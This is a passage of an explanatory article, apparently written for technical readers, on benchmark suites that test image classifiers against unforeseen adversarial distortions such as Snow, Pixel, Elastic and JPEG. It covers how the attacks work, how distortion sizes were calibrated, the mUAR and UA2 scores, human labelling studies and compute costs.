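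At the medium limit of 0.1, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can change a value by about 25 of the usual 255 levels, so a red polygon stays reddish. The attacker optimises only colour and brightness, so the polygon's shape and position do not change. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the random polygons themselves. Before any optimisation, they reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 6.3%, while none of the other seven core attacks took it below 47% in the same test.

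### Pixel

The Pixel attack makes a picture look as if it came from a cheap camera. It divides the picture into square blocks and averages the colour within each one, and the attacker chooses how strongly to average each block. Kaufmann and colleagues based this attack, too, on an ordinary image corruption.

The simplest way to give a block an adjustable strength s is to blend its original pixels with their average:

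new value = (1 − s) · old value + s · block average

A block of four pixels with values 40, 80, 120 and 160 has an average of 100. At half strength, the attack changes them to 70, 90, 110 and 130, and at full strength it sets all four to 100. As the strength increases, each pixel moves towards the average at a rate equal to its original distance from it, which gives PGD its gradient. In a patch of clear sky, these distances are close to zero, so the attacker gains almost nothing by averaging it and does better to use the budget on an eye or a line of text.

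Pixel has an L2 limit, so the squares of all the strengths can total at most ε². If a strength of 1 means full averaging, the medium limit of 5 lets the attacker flatten 25 blocks completely or 100 blocks by half. The low limit of 3 allows 9 complete blocks, and the high limit of 10 allows 100. Although the result looks smooth and blurry, Kaufmann and colleagues found that Pixel makes mostly high-frequency changes. This makes sense because averaging removes fine detail and leaves abrupt steps at the edges of the blocks.

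### Texture

Texture removes detail from a picture, whereas most of the extra attacks add something. The program first runs a Canny edge detector, which smooths the picture slightly, measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and thins the places with the sharpest changes into narrow lines. It keeps the strong lines and any weak ones that join them. The Texture program paints these lines black and whitens the other pixels, and the attacker chooses how much to whiten each one. Full whitening would turn a photograph of a leopard into an outline drawing without the fur. With less whitening, the attacker can leave patches of misleading texture and wipe out those that would help the classifier. The Canny method involves yes-or-no decisions and isn't differentiable, but the attack doesn't need it to be, because the program finds the edges in the original picture and keeps them fixed.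 How much whitening the limits allow is less clear. If 0 stands for no whitening and 1 for pure white, the medium limit of 0.03 on ImageNet would raise a brightness of 90 only to 95, and the picture would look like the original with black outlines. Even the high limit of 0.2 would raise that pixel only to 123. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the result as a silhouette, so the program may instead start from a heavily whitened picture and let the attacker vary the whitening around that.

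### The other extra attacks

Fog and three of the new extras, Polkadot, Prison and FBM, cover part of the picture. Polkadot draws randomly coloured circles around random points and lets the attacker choose their sizes. Prison places grey bars across the picture, and the attacker may change only the pixels inside the bars. It derives from earlier patch attacks, in which the attacker has complete control over a small region but can't change the rest. FBM (fractional Brownian motion) overlays several layers of Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern from computer graphics, from coarse to fine. Perlin noise assigns an arrow to each point of a grid and blends the arrows' effects into smooth light and dark areas, so the attacker changes the pattern by changing the arrows.

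Two attacks move parts of the picture. Klotski cuts the picture into blocks and shifts each one by an amount that the attacker optimises. Neighbouring blocks can move in different directions, which creates breaks that Elastic prevents by smoothing its arrows. Whirlpool twists the picture around several centres, and the attacker chooses the strength of each twist.

The HSV attack changes an image's colours. It represents each pixel by hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (how bright it is), and runs PGD on those numbers instead of on red, green and blue. It also applies a Gaussian blur, which Kaufmann and colleagues added because it made the attack easier to optimise.

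Blur and Mix both blend the image with a second one. In Blur, the second image is a blurred copy of the first. The attacker chooses the proportions at each pixel, and the program smooths them so that sharp areas fade gradually into blurred ones. Mix works the same way, but its second image shows an object of a different class. It adapts a common technique in which developers blend pairs of training images.

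Of the nineteen attacks, Mix could most obviously change a picture's true label, because it blends in a second picture. Its L2 limit on ImageNet is 10 at the medium size and 40 at the high size. At the high limit, the second picture can contribute about 18% to each of the 50,176 pixels or, ignoring the smoothing, completely replace a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, which could hold a whole small object. The suite's human study tested whether people could still label the distorted pictures, but it covered only the core attacks, which do not include Mix.

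Edge also uses the Canny detector, but to choose which pixels the attacker may change. An ordinary PGD attack then alters the colours of those pixels. At the medium size it can change a colour value by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels, which is roughly six times the limit of the medium L∞ attack that Kaufmann and colleagues use for comparison. They class Edge among the attacks outside the Lp family, but every picture it can produce at this size lies within an L∞ limit of about 25 levels. A network that fully withstood L∞ attacks of that size would therefore withstand Edge as well.

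### Settings and running cost

Each attack comes in a low, a medium and a high distortion size, and Kaufmann and colleagues report mainly on the medium one. For the core attacks, they used these settings:

| Core attack | Norm on the settings | Steps, ImageNet | Steps, CIFAR-10 | Medium size, ImageNet | Medium size, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | L∞ | 80 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Glitch | L∞ | 90 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
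| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 90 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel | L2 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| JPEG | L∞ | 80 | 50 | 3/255 | 3/255 |
| Elastic | L2 | 100 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Snow | L2 | 100 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Gabor | L∞ | 100 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Only Snow and Gabor have different medium sizes on the two datasets. The other six attacks may still differ in severity between datasets, because CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. For example, if the Pixel attack uses blocks of the same size on both datasets, a CIFAR-10 picture contains far fewer blocks, so flattening 25 of them destroys a much larger share of the picture.

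The number of steps also limits how far an attacker can search. In the standard L∞ version of PGD, each step moves a setting by a fixed amount. Kaleidoscope on ImageNet takes 90 steps of 0.005, or 0.45 in total, which is more than enough to cross the allowed range from −0.1 to 0.1. Wood on CIFAR-10 takes 70 steps of 0.000625, or about 0.044 in total, which is less than half the width of its medium range (0.1). Since the settings start from random values, one that starts at the wrong end of the range can't reach the other. Kaufmann and colleagues searched for the step sizes that did the most damage, so small steps may suit this attack. If not, the accuracies they measured against it are somewhat too high.

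In timing tests on a ResNet-50, using batches of 200 images on a single A100 GPU, most of the attacks were "not significantly slower" than an equivalent PGD attack. Every step requires passing the image forward through the network and the gradient back, and drawing rings or polygons adds little computation to that.

The whole test still takes much more computation than a standard one, because it runs eight attacks with many steps each. On ImageNet, the core attacks take 740 steps per picture, nearly fifteen times the 50 steps of the PGD attack that Kaufmann and colleagues run for comparison. For the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, that is 37 million forward and backward passes at one distortion size, and three times as many at all three. The eleven extra attacks would add 600 steps per picture, so leaving them out of the score saves a little under half the computation. On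 CIFAR-10, the core attacks need only 400 steps, on much smaller pictures, and Kaufmann and colleagues offer CIFAR-10-UA as a way to try out new defences and attacks with less computation.

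## Why were these kinds of distortion chosen?

Nobody has a catalogue of the distortions that real attackers use, so the builders of the suites could not sample from one. They began with practical requirements and then tried to vary the set. In 2020, Kang and colleagues observed that researchers had few ready-to-use attacks, and that most of these, apart from elastic warping, were Lp attacks.

### The practical requirements

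Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that were differentiable, fast and easy to optimise, with exact limits and adjustable strength. The attacks also had to work on different datasets, leave the content of a picture recognisable, and not need a second neural network to generate the pictures. Most earlier attacks outside the Lp family failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

The last requirement excluded attacks that use generative models. One type uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and can turn a new code into a new picture. Kang and colleagues considered such attacks weak and thought they worked only on simple kinds of picture. Haonan Qiu and colleagues (2019) edited pictures with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce pictures by competing with another trained to spot fakes. Such training is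 often unstable. Kaufmann and colleagues add that generated changes are hard to bound, so there is no good counterpart to ε. A tester also can't easily tell whether an attack failed because the classifier is robust or because the generator is poor.

The attacks had to be fast, so they could not use brute force to find the worst distortion. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2017) fooled networks by rotating and shifting pictures, trying many combinations to find the worst one. That is feasible with three settings (an angle and two shifts), since ten values for each give 1,000 combinations. Sixty settings with ten values each would give 10^60 combinations, and most attacks in the suites have thousands of settings.

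The requirement that attacks work on any image dataset excluded some of the best-known physical attacks. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues (2016) fooled face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames, and Ivan Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on stop signs. Both attacks require making a physical object, and each suits only one kind of image.

A few existing attacks qualified. Kaufmann and colleagues name three that change a picture's colours and one that warps it, which they adapted into Elastic. They considered these attacks too few and too similar to test whether a defence generalises.

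The early suite only partly met the dataset requirement. Kang and colleagues published calibrated distortion sizes for eight attacks on ImageNet-100 but for only five on CIFAR-10 (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic). Fog, snow and Gabor, three of the six held-out attacks, had no calibrated sizes for CIFAR-10 until the 2023 suite.

### Ordinary image damage as raw material

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of every version of the suites, had already built a benchmark with Thomas Dietterich, published in 2018, that became known as ImageNet-C. It adds common corruptions, such as snow, fog and compression, to ImageNet pictures at random and measures how well a classifier performs on average. Kaufmann and colleagues say that four of their attacks, Pixel, Snow, JPEG and Fog, are based on these corruptions.

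Almost all the damage from the Snow, JPEG and Pixel attacks comes from optimising their settings against the network. In a test on 1,000 pictures, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 labelled 75.2% of the undistorted ones correctly. With randomly chosen settings, its accuracy was still 74.8% under Snow, 74.3% under JPEG and 74.1% under Pixel. When the attacker optimised the settings, accuracy fell to 3.1%, 0% and 4.8% respectively. Kang and colleagues had noticed that the flakes in the 2020 version of Snow grew fainter during optimisation, and that light snow in the right places misled the classifier more than heavy random snow.

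Kang and colleagues justify the fog attack by pointing to self-driving cars, for which failure in bad weather is dangerous, and present it as a stricter stress test than random fog. But real weather isn't optimised to fool a particular network, and an attacker with full access to the network has no obvious reason to make a distortion look like fog. The attack therefore doesn't closely represent either real weather or a likely opponent, though it does show how badly a network can fail under changes that people recognise as fog.

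### Attacks that look different but rank networks alike

A benchmark needs attacks that give different information about a classifier. Attacks that look as different as fog, snow and a pattern of stripes may still give much the same information. If every network that resists fog also resists snow, testing with snow adds little to testing with fog.

In the 2019 study, Kang and colleagues checked for this by correlating UAR scores, which compare a network's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy of networks trained on that attack. For each pair of attacks, they calculated the correlation between the scores of the seven adversarially trained networks whose training included neither attack. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. They had to leave out networks trained on either attack because a network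 trained on fog, for example, does well on fog for a reason unrelated to snow.

Scores on the Lp attacks were correlated with each other, as were scores on fog, Gabor and snow. In its announcement, OpenAI concluded that the usual tests, against L∞ and L2, give "very similar information", and that researchers should choose test attacks unlike those they trained on. The four attacks recommended in 2019 seem to follow from this. L1 can represent the Lp group, and fog can represent the group of three. The other two attacks are elastic and L2-JPEG.

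With only seven networks, two unrelated sets of scores will show a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Since there are many pairs to compare, some of the apparent similarities could be accidental. The grouping does make sense, though, because fog, snow and Gabor all add something over the picture without moving its contents, whereas elastic moves them.

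The accuracies that Kaufmann and colleagues published for ten networks allow a similar comparison for the 2023 attacks. These are some of the correlations they give:

| Pair of attacks | Correlation across ten networks |
|---|---|
| Snow and L∞ | 0.97 |
| JPEG and L∞ | 0.89 |
| JPEG and Snow | 0.89 |
| Elastic and Gabor | 0.89 |
| Snow and Gabor | −0.03 |
| JPEG and Elastic | −0.14 |

These ten networks rank almost the same under Snow as under an L∞ attack, although the two distortions look nothing alike. Snow's earlier correlation with Gabor has disappeared. Four of the ten had undergone adversarial training against L∞ or L2 and do well on both L∞ and Snow, so much of the 0.97 correlation comes from the difference between them and the other six. In 2019, every network in the comparison had undergone some kind of adversarial training. The attacks have also changed since then. The similarity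 between two attacks therefore depends on the networks and distortion sizes compared, and a set of attacks that was varied in 2019 may not be varied for later networks.

### How the scored set changed

| Attack | Recommended in 2019 | Scored in 2020 | Scored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JPEG | Yes, with an L2 limit | Yes, with an L∞ limit | Yes, with an L∞ limit |
| L1 | Yes | Yes | No |
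| Fog | Yes | Yes | No, an extra attack |
| Snow, Gabor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel | No | No | Yes |

The 2020 suite restored snow and Gabor alongside fog. Kang and colleagues justified the larger set by its breadth, since their new attacks cover occlusion, spatial similarity and simulated weather, which they considered absent from earlier attacks. They wanted a high score to require robustness to several held-out attacks at once. But the score weighted all six attacks equally, so half of it depended on fog, snow and Gabor, whose results had been correlated the year before. The set also still included L1, although developers could train on the closely related L∞ and L2 attacks.

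L1 was dropped in 2023, along with the other Lp attacks on pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues give no reason for demoting Fog beyond their general criteria for the core attacks.

The 2020 results suggest a reason for removing fog. Kang and colleagues measured the best accuracy a network could reach against an attack after training on it. When they raised the limit for Gabor fourfold, from 400 to 1,600, this accuracy fell from 66.2% to 14.6%. The same increase for snow, from 2 to 8, lowered it from 65.6% to 41.2%. For fog, it fell only from 68.4% to 64.7% as the limit rose from 2,048 to 8,192. A network trained on fog could evidently cope with nearly as much of it as the program could produce. If the rebuilt version behaves similarly, fog would have been a natural candidate for removal. Its overlap with snow and Gabor might have been another reason, though that would not explain why both of those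 stayed.

### Can people still recognise the pictures?

An attack is a fair test only if the image's correct label is still correct after the distortion. According to OpenAI's announcement, the developers of the first version judged this by eye, looking at images distorted to different degrees and choosing the widest range in which a person could still recognise them.

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues paid people five cents per label to classify pictures attacked at the medium distortion sizes. For each picture, people chose from a set of labels or marked it as too corrupted, which took them about four seconds. Four people rated each picture, and the majority answer counted. The last column of the table is 100% minus the first two figures, and presumably consists of wrong labels.

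| Pictures | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Kaufmann and colleagues report an average human accuracy of 91.2% on the attacked pictures, 4.2 percentage points lower than on the undistorted ones, though the eight rows average 90.75%. They conclude that the attacks preserve the meaning of the pictures and that classifiers are still far from matching people.

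Every figure in the first two columns is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with each row covering 500 pictures. If so, sampling error alone could move a result near 92% by about 2.4 points either way, and the differences among most of the attacks would be too small to interpret. Glitch is clearly worse than the others, and people gave up on about one in six of its pictures.

The remainder column is less reassuring than the average. Wrong labels rise from 0.4% on undistorted pictures to an average of 4.8% on attacked ones. Part of this increase may come from how people used the "too corrupted" option. They chose it, or disagreed, more often on undistorted pictures than on JPEG-attacked ones, which is hard to explain if the column measures only visible damage.

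The task was also much easier than the classifier's. In the example Kaufmann and colleagues show, the choices are a Granny Smith apple, a pretzel, a pufferfish and a saxophone. Someone who can make out only a rough brass-coloured shape will choose the saxophone. An ImageNet classifier must choose among a thousand classes, many of them breeds of dog, and a distortion could wipe out the details that separate two breeds while leaving the animal recognisable as a dog. The instructions also told people that one of the labels was present, so they could not report that the picture now seemed to show something else. The study did not cover the high sizes. For the medium sizes, it is good evidence that the main object usually stays recognisable, but weaker evidence that the exact ImageNet label still fits.

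In their account of the study, Kaufmann and colleagues also do not name the classifier that the attacks targeted. This may matter, because OpenAI's announcement shows the same attack distorting a picture of an espresso maker much more when the network under attack is better defended. The people in the study may therefore have had an easier time if their pictures were made against a poorly defended network.

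Even so, distortions that destroy a picture's label can't explain most of the classifiers' errors. The best of the ten networks listed by Kaufmann and colleagues classifies only 23.8% of Glitch pictures correctly, compared with 80.2% for people. If the fifth of Glitch pictures that people missed had all lost their labels, the highest possible average accuracy over the eight attacks would fall by only about 2.5 points.

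### How far a hand-picked set can stand for unforeseen attacks

The developers of the suites also decided which attacks would count as unforeseen. Kang and colleagues accept that doing well on their set does not guarantee robustness to every conceivable attack. They defend the set as a varied test distribution, like those researchers use to study other mismatches between training and test data, and argue that good performance on it would already show robustness to several things that earlier tests left out.

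This is a reasonable defence of using the suites to find weaknesses. A network that fails on warping and snow isn't robust in general, whatever the developers left out. A high average is harder to defend as an estimate of robustness to attacks nobody has thought of. For the average to be a good estimate, the chosen attacks would have to resemble the missing ones, and there is no defined population to compare them with. In Kaufmann and colleagues' score, the population of attacks is just their eight, all equally likely.

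The choice of distortions can decide which of two networks scores higher. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, a vision transformer adversarially trained against L∞ averages 25.8% over the core attacks, while ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network without adversarial training, averages 19.2%. Without JPEG and Snow, the two attacks that tracked L∞ in the correlations above, the remaining six would be an equally plausible set, but the transformer would average 21.1% and ConvNeXt-V2-large 24.9%.

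Some familiar kinds of distortion are missing. OpenAI's announcement gives fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers as examples of possible unforeseen attacks, but the practical requirements exclude both. Rotations and generated pictures are missing as well. The 2023 scored set also has no attack devoted to changing colours, since HSV is one of the extras.

Prison, another of the extras, is the closest thing to a patch attack. But on ImageNet at the medium size, the attacker can change a colour value inside Prison's grey bars by only 0.03, or about 8 of the usual 255 levels, whereas someone printing a sticker can use any colours the printer can produce.

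## How is a classifier scored on the suites?

Both suites start from robust accuracy, Acc(A, ε, M), the share of test images that network M labels correctly after attack A at distortion size ε. They then reduce the accuracies across attacks and distortion sizes to a single score. The 2020 suite divides a network's accuracy by that of networks trained on the same attack, while the 2023 suite takes a plain average.

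### Why one distortion size can mislead

Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against L2 attacks of size 9,600, then tested it at a series of sizes with both L2 attacks and Elastic attacks, which warp the image. The network seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes, so testing only those sizes would have suggested that its robustness to L2 carried over to warping. The tests at large sizes showed that it did not.

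Very large distortion sizes are no better as a single test, because every network fails and the tester can't tell a good defence from a bad one. Comparisons between attacks are also easy to skew. In the transfer study, Kang and colleagues deliberately picked size ranges that were harsher for some attacks than for others, which made L1 and elastic look stronger than they did in the full results.

The 2019 score was meant to avoid these problems. OpenAI described three steps: attacking the network with varied distortions, using a wide range of distortion sizes, and comparing the results with those of a strong defence designed with knowledge of the distortion.

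### ATA, the standard of comparison

Adversarial training accuracy (ATA) measures how well that informed defence does:

ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, M[A, ε′])

M[A, ε′] is a network trained on attack A at sizes up to ε′. The best training size is usually larger than the test size. Kang and colleagues draw training sizes at random up to ε′, so a typical training picture is less distorted than ε′ allows. Too large a training size can also lower accuracy. In OpenAI's example, accuracy against an attack peaked at a training size of 8, because this was enough to resist the attack and training at larger sizes reduced accuracy on undistorted pictures.

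ATA is the best result among a limited number of networks with one architecture (ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100), so a better defence against the same attack may exist. Kang and colleagues recommend using their ATA values even for other architectures, which keeps scores comparable.

### Choosing the six sizes

For each attack, they chose six distortion sizes as follows:

1. The smallest size is the largest one at which an adversarially trained network is still about as accurate as an ordinary network on undistorted pictures. On ImageNet-100, this means within 3 points of 87%.
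2. The largest size is the smallest one that either pushes the accuracy of an adversarially trained network below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.
3. Between these limits, the size doubles at each step, and they calculate ATA for every size.
4. From this list, they keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of the L∞ attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. "Closest" means that the six absolute differences have the smallest sum.

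For Gabor, repeatedly doubling the size from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten sizes, and there are 210 ways to pick six of them. The selected sizes are 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Their ATA values differ from those of L∞ by 0.6, 2.3, 3.6, 0.7, 4.6 and 1.7, a total of 13.5. The selection skips 50, 100 and 200. Gabor's ATA falls only from 79.8 to 66.2 between 25 and 400, so including several of the skipped sizes would have made the attack look weaker than it is.

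(By the second rule, the Gabor range should have ended at 1,600, where ATA is already down to 14.6. The extra size makes no difference, since the last step discards it.)

Kang and colleagues published the resulting ATA values for ImageNet-100, in percent:

| Attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (reference) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
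| L1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 404.8 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 409.1 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 369.1 |

### UAR, the score against one attack

Unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR) adds up a network's accuracies at the six sizes and divides by the sum of the ATA values:

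UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε1, M) + … + Acc(A, ε6, M)] / [ATA(A, ε1) + … + ATA(A, ε6)]

Here is an example for Elastic. The ATA values are the published ones, but the network and its accuracies are invented.

| Distortion size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (published) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Accuracy (invented) | 84 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 260 |

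The network's UAR is 100 × 260 / 402.3 = 64.6. This is its average accuracy over the six sizes (43.3%) as a percentage of the average ATA (67.1%), so it doesn't mean that the network labels 64.6% of warped pictures correctly.

Dividing at each size first and then averaging the six ratios would give only 54.3, because the network's failures at sizes 8 and 16 would count as much as its successes at 0.25 and 0.5. That method is also unstable when ATA is tiny. If a network gets 3.3% under JPEG at the largest size, where ATA is 1.1%, the ratio is 300%, which would contribute 50 points to an average of six ratios. In UAR, the same 3.3% contributes 0.9 points.

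The drawback of adding first is that mild distortions dominate the score. The four smaller Elastic sizes contribute 322.8 of the 402.3 points in the denominator. A network that matched ATA at those sizes but misclassified every image at sizes 8 and 16 would therefore still score 80.2.

A UAR of 100 means that a network does as well overall as networks trained on the attack. A network with a better design or more training data can score above 100. The formula on the code page omits the factor of 100, so a UAR of 0.65 there corresponds to 65 in the 2020 paper.

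### What normalising cannot equalise

At the largest size, ATA is 1.1 for JPEG and 64.7 for Fog. The calibration rules explain the gap. For JPEG, doubling the size from 1 to 2 lowers ATA from 34.8 to almost zero, well below the threshold of 25. Fog's ATA stays well above the threshold, so its range presumably ended where the pictures began to confuse people. Matching the sizes to L∞ couldn't correct this, because none of the listed Fog sizes was strong enough. Fog's six ATA values differ from those of L∞ by a total of 86.8 points, compared with 13.5 for Gabor.

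Dividing by ATA puts the two attacks on a common scale, but the largest distortion size affects the Fog score much more than the JPEG score. A network that matched ATA at the five smaller sizes and misclassified every picture at the largest would score 99.7 on JPEG and 85.6 on Fog. The Fog score drops more because a network trained on fog can mostly withstand even the strongest fog, so ATA is high at that size.

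### mUAR, the score for the 2020 suite

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six held-out attacks:

mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

mUAR combines 36 robust accuracies. Kang and colleagues report UAR against L∞ and L2 separately, because developers may train on those two attacks. A network that scored 100 on one held-out attack and 0 on the other five would have an mUAR of 16.7, so a defence built for a single attack can't do well unless it also helps against others. However, three scores of 100 and three of 0 would give an mUAR of 50, the same as scoring 50 on every attack.

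### UA2, the score for the 2023 suite

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the comparison with trained networks. Their score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is the average robust accuracy over the eight core attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) × sum over A of Acc(A, εA, f)

Here f is the classifier and εA is the single distortion size used for attack A. The low, medium and high sizes give three separate scores, and "UA2" on its own means the score at medium size.

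For ConvNeXt-V2-large, the convolutional network mentioned earlier, the eight accuracies are, from highest to lowest:

| Elastic | Wood | Gabor | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Pixel | Snow | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.1 | 34.4 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

They add up to 153.6, and dividing by 8 gives a UA2 of 19.2.

This number is easier to interpret than a UAR. If someone picks one of the eight attacks at random and applies it to a random test picture, the network has a 19.2% chance of labelling the result correctly. The score also doesn't depend on how well anyone could train a ResNet-50 in 2019.

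The attacks start from random settings, so repeating a test gives slightly different results. Kaufmann and colleagues tested two networks with five random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points. A difference of one point between two networks is therefore very unlikely to come from the attack's starting point, although retraining the same network might cause a larger change.

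mUAR and UA2 scores are not comparable, even when the attacks have the same names. The 2020 evaluation used a hundred classes and targeted attacks, while the 2023 score covers ImageNet's thousand classes and counts any wrong label as a failure. Both changes tend to lower accuracy.

### What the two scores reward and hide

UA2 doesn't include an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. If a network has 15% accuracy under Pixel, its defence might be poor, or 15% might be close to the best achievable. The score alone doesn't show which, but a tester could use an ATA value for Pixel to tell the two cases apart.

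Without normalisation, an attack also has more influence on the ranking when networks differ widely in their accuracy on it. Among the ten networks that Kaufmann and colleagues list in detail, accuracy ranges from 0% to 52.6% under JPEG but only from 0.3% to 17.2% under Pixel. Because UA2 gives the two attacks equal weight, the gap between the best and worst network contributes 6.6 points of UA2 on JPEG and 2.1 on Pixel.

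Scoring at a single size brings back part of the problem that the 2020 suite was designed to avoid. Reporting all three levels would help, but they span a much narrower range than the 2020 sizes did. The largest Elastic size was 64 times the smallest in 2020 but is only 5 times the smallest in 2023. For Snow, the factor fell from 128 to 2.5. But the medium sizes are strong enough that a standard ResNet-50 has a UA2 of just 1.6, so a network can't get most of its score from distortions that barely affect it, as it can with UAR.

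Neither score shows whether a classifier fails completely on one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 19.2 even though it gets every picture wrong under the JPEG attack. If the score were the accuracy under the worst of the eight attacks, this network would get 0, the same as the standard ResNet-50.

Even accuracy under the worst single attack can overstate a network's robustness. Suppose one attack fools the network on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture fools the network every time. Both suites average over attacks, so their scores reflect an attacker who doesn't choose the attack to suit the picture.

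Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, measured how far average and worst-case scores can differ. They tested 16 defended networks on CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack, including Elastic and two forms of JPEG from the earlier suites, at 20 strengths each. Like UAR, their competitiveness ratio divides a network's accuracy by that of networks trained on the attack, here ResNet-18s. But they compute the ratio separately for each of the 180 combinations of attack and strength, then report either the average or the minimum. The best average was 67.76, and the best minimum was 3.30. The three networks with the highest minimums ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the average.

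A minimum also has a weakness, because one very strong attack, or one combination with a tiny reference accuracy, can determine the score and hide progress on the other 179 combinations. A mean is therefore useful for tracking progress, but anyone relying on a classifier against a real opponent also needs the separate accuracies.

### What an evaluation costs

In the 2019 study, Kang and colleagues reported that an evaluation takes about 1 GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour). Adversarially training a network takes more than 192 GPU-hours, or more than a day on one of their eight-GPU machines.

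A rough count of passes through the network gives a similar ratio. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, so 200 attack steps on each take a million forward and backward passes. Training goes through roughly 130,000 images 90 times, with ten attack steps and one update for each image, which takes almost 130 million passes. An evaluation here seems to cover one attack at one size, so the 36 evaluations for an mUAR would take about 36 GPU-hours.

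Most of the compute for UAR goes into the reference values. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks for the 2020 suite at 192 GPU-hours each, or more than 9,200 GPU-hours in total. Other researchers don't have to repeat this, because the ATA values are public and a UAR needs only six evaluations. But anyone who wants to add an attack has to train new networks before it can count towards a score. With ten training sizes, as for Gabor, this would take more than 1,900 GPU-hours.

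UA2 avoids this computation because it uses no reference values. Reference values for the eight core attacks at six sizes each would again require training 48 networks, now on all of ImageNet, which has about ten times as many pictures as ImageNet-100. At the 2019 rate, that would take over 90,000 GPU-hours. Testing a classifier still takes about as many passes, 37 million for a UA2 at one level compared with 36 million for an mUAR, because UA2 uses fewer steps and sizes but ten times as many pictures.

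Testing at many strengths soon requires a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues limited their leaderboard to CIFAR-10 because running 180 attacks on large networks with ImageNet images would take too long.

### How CIFAR-10-UA differs

For the 2020 version of CIFAR-10-UA, Kang and colleagues used ResNet-56 as the reference architecture and changed the calibration. They started each attack at a size that looked small and doubled it until the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell below 40%, instead of 25%. They set the threshold higher because random guessing is right 10% of the time with CIFAR-10's ten classes, compared with 1% for a hundred classes.

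The small pictures also change what a given size means. These are some of the ATA values for the two datasets at equal sizes:

| Attack and size | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, 0.5 | 83.2 | 72.1 |
| Elastic, 2 | 78.1 | 45.4 |
| JPEG, 0.5 | 72.8 | 69.7 |
| JPEG, 1 | 34.8 | 35.4 |

Elastic does far more damage on CIFAR-10, as one would expect, since a two-pixel shift is a much larger fraction of the width of a 32-pixel-wide image than of a 224-pixel-wide one. JPEG has a similar effect on both datasets, perhaps because it works on 8-by-8 blocks of values whatever the image size.

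The 2020 version has a larger gap. It has no calibrated sizes for Fog, Snow and Gabor on CIFAR-10, so nobody can compute the six-part mUAR for that dataset from the published tables. An average over the remaining three attacks, L1, JPEG and Elastic, would be a different score. Kang and colleagues also had trouble training networks against larger L1 and L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and left those runs out. They suspected that the small size of the images caused the trouble.

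The UA2 of Kaufmann and colleagues avoids this problem, since it covers all eight core attacks on both datasets and needs no reference architecture. Scores on the two datasets still aren't interchangeable, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand.

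## How do classifiers trained on Lp attacks fare against held-out ones?

Adversarial training on an Lp attack makes a classifier considerably more accurate under most of the distortions in the suites, though it helps much more against the attack used in training. Beyond a certain strength, training on L∞ keeps raising accuracy against L∞ but lowers it against the held-out attacks. Kang and colleagues found both effects in experiments in 2019 and 2020. Results from the 2023 suite confirm the first effect with other attacks and larger networks, but the published results stop at about the training strength where accuracy against held-out attacks would begin to fall.

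### The 2019 experiments

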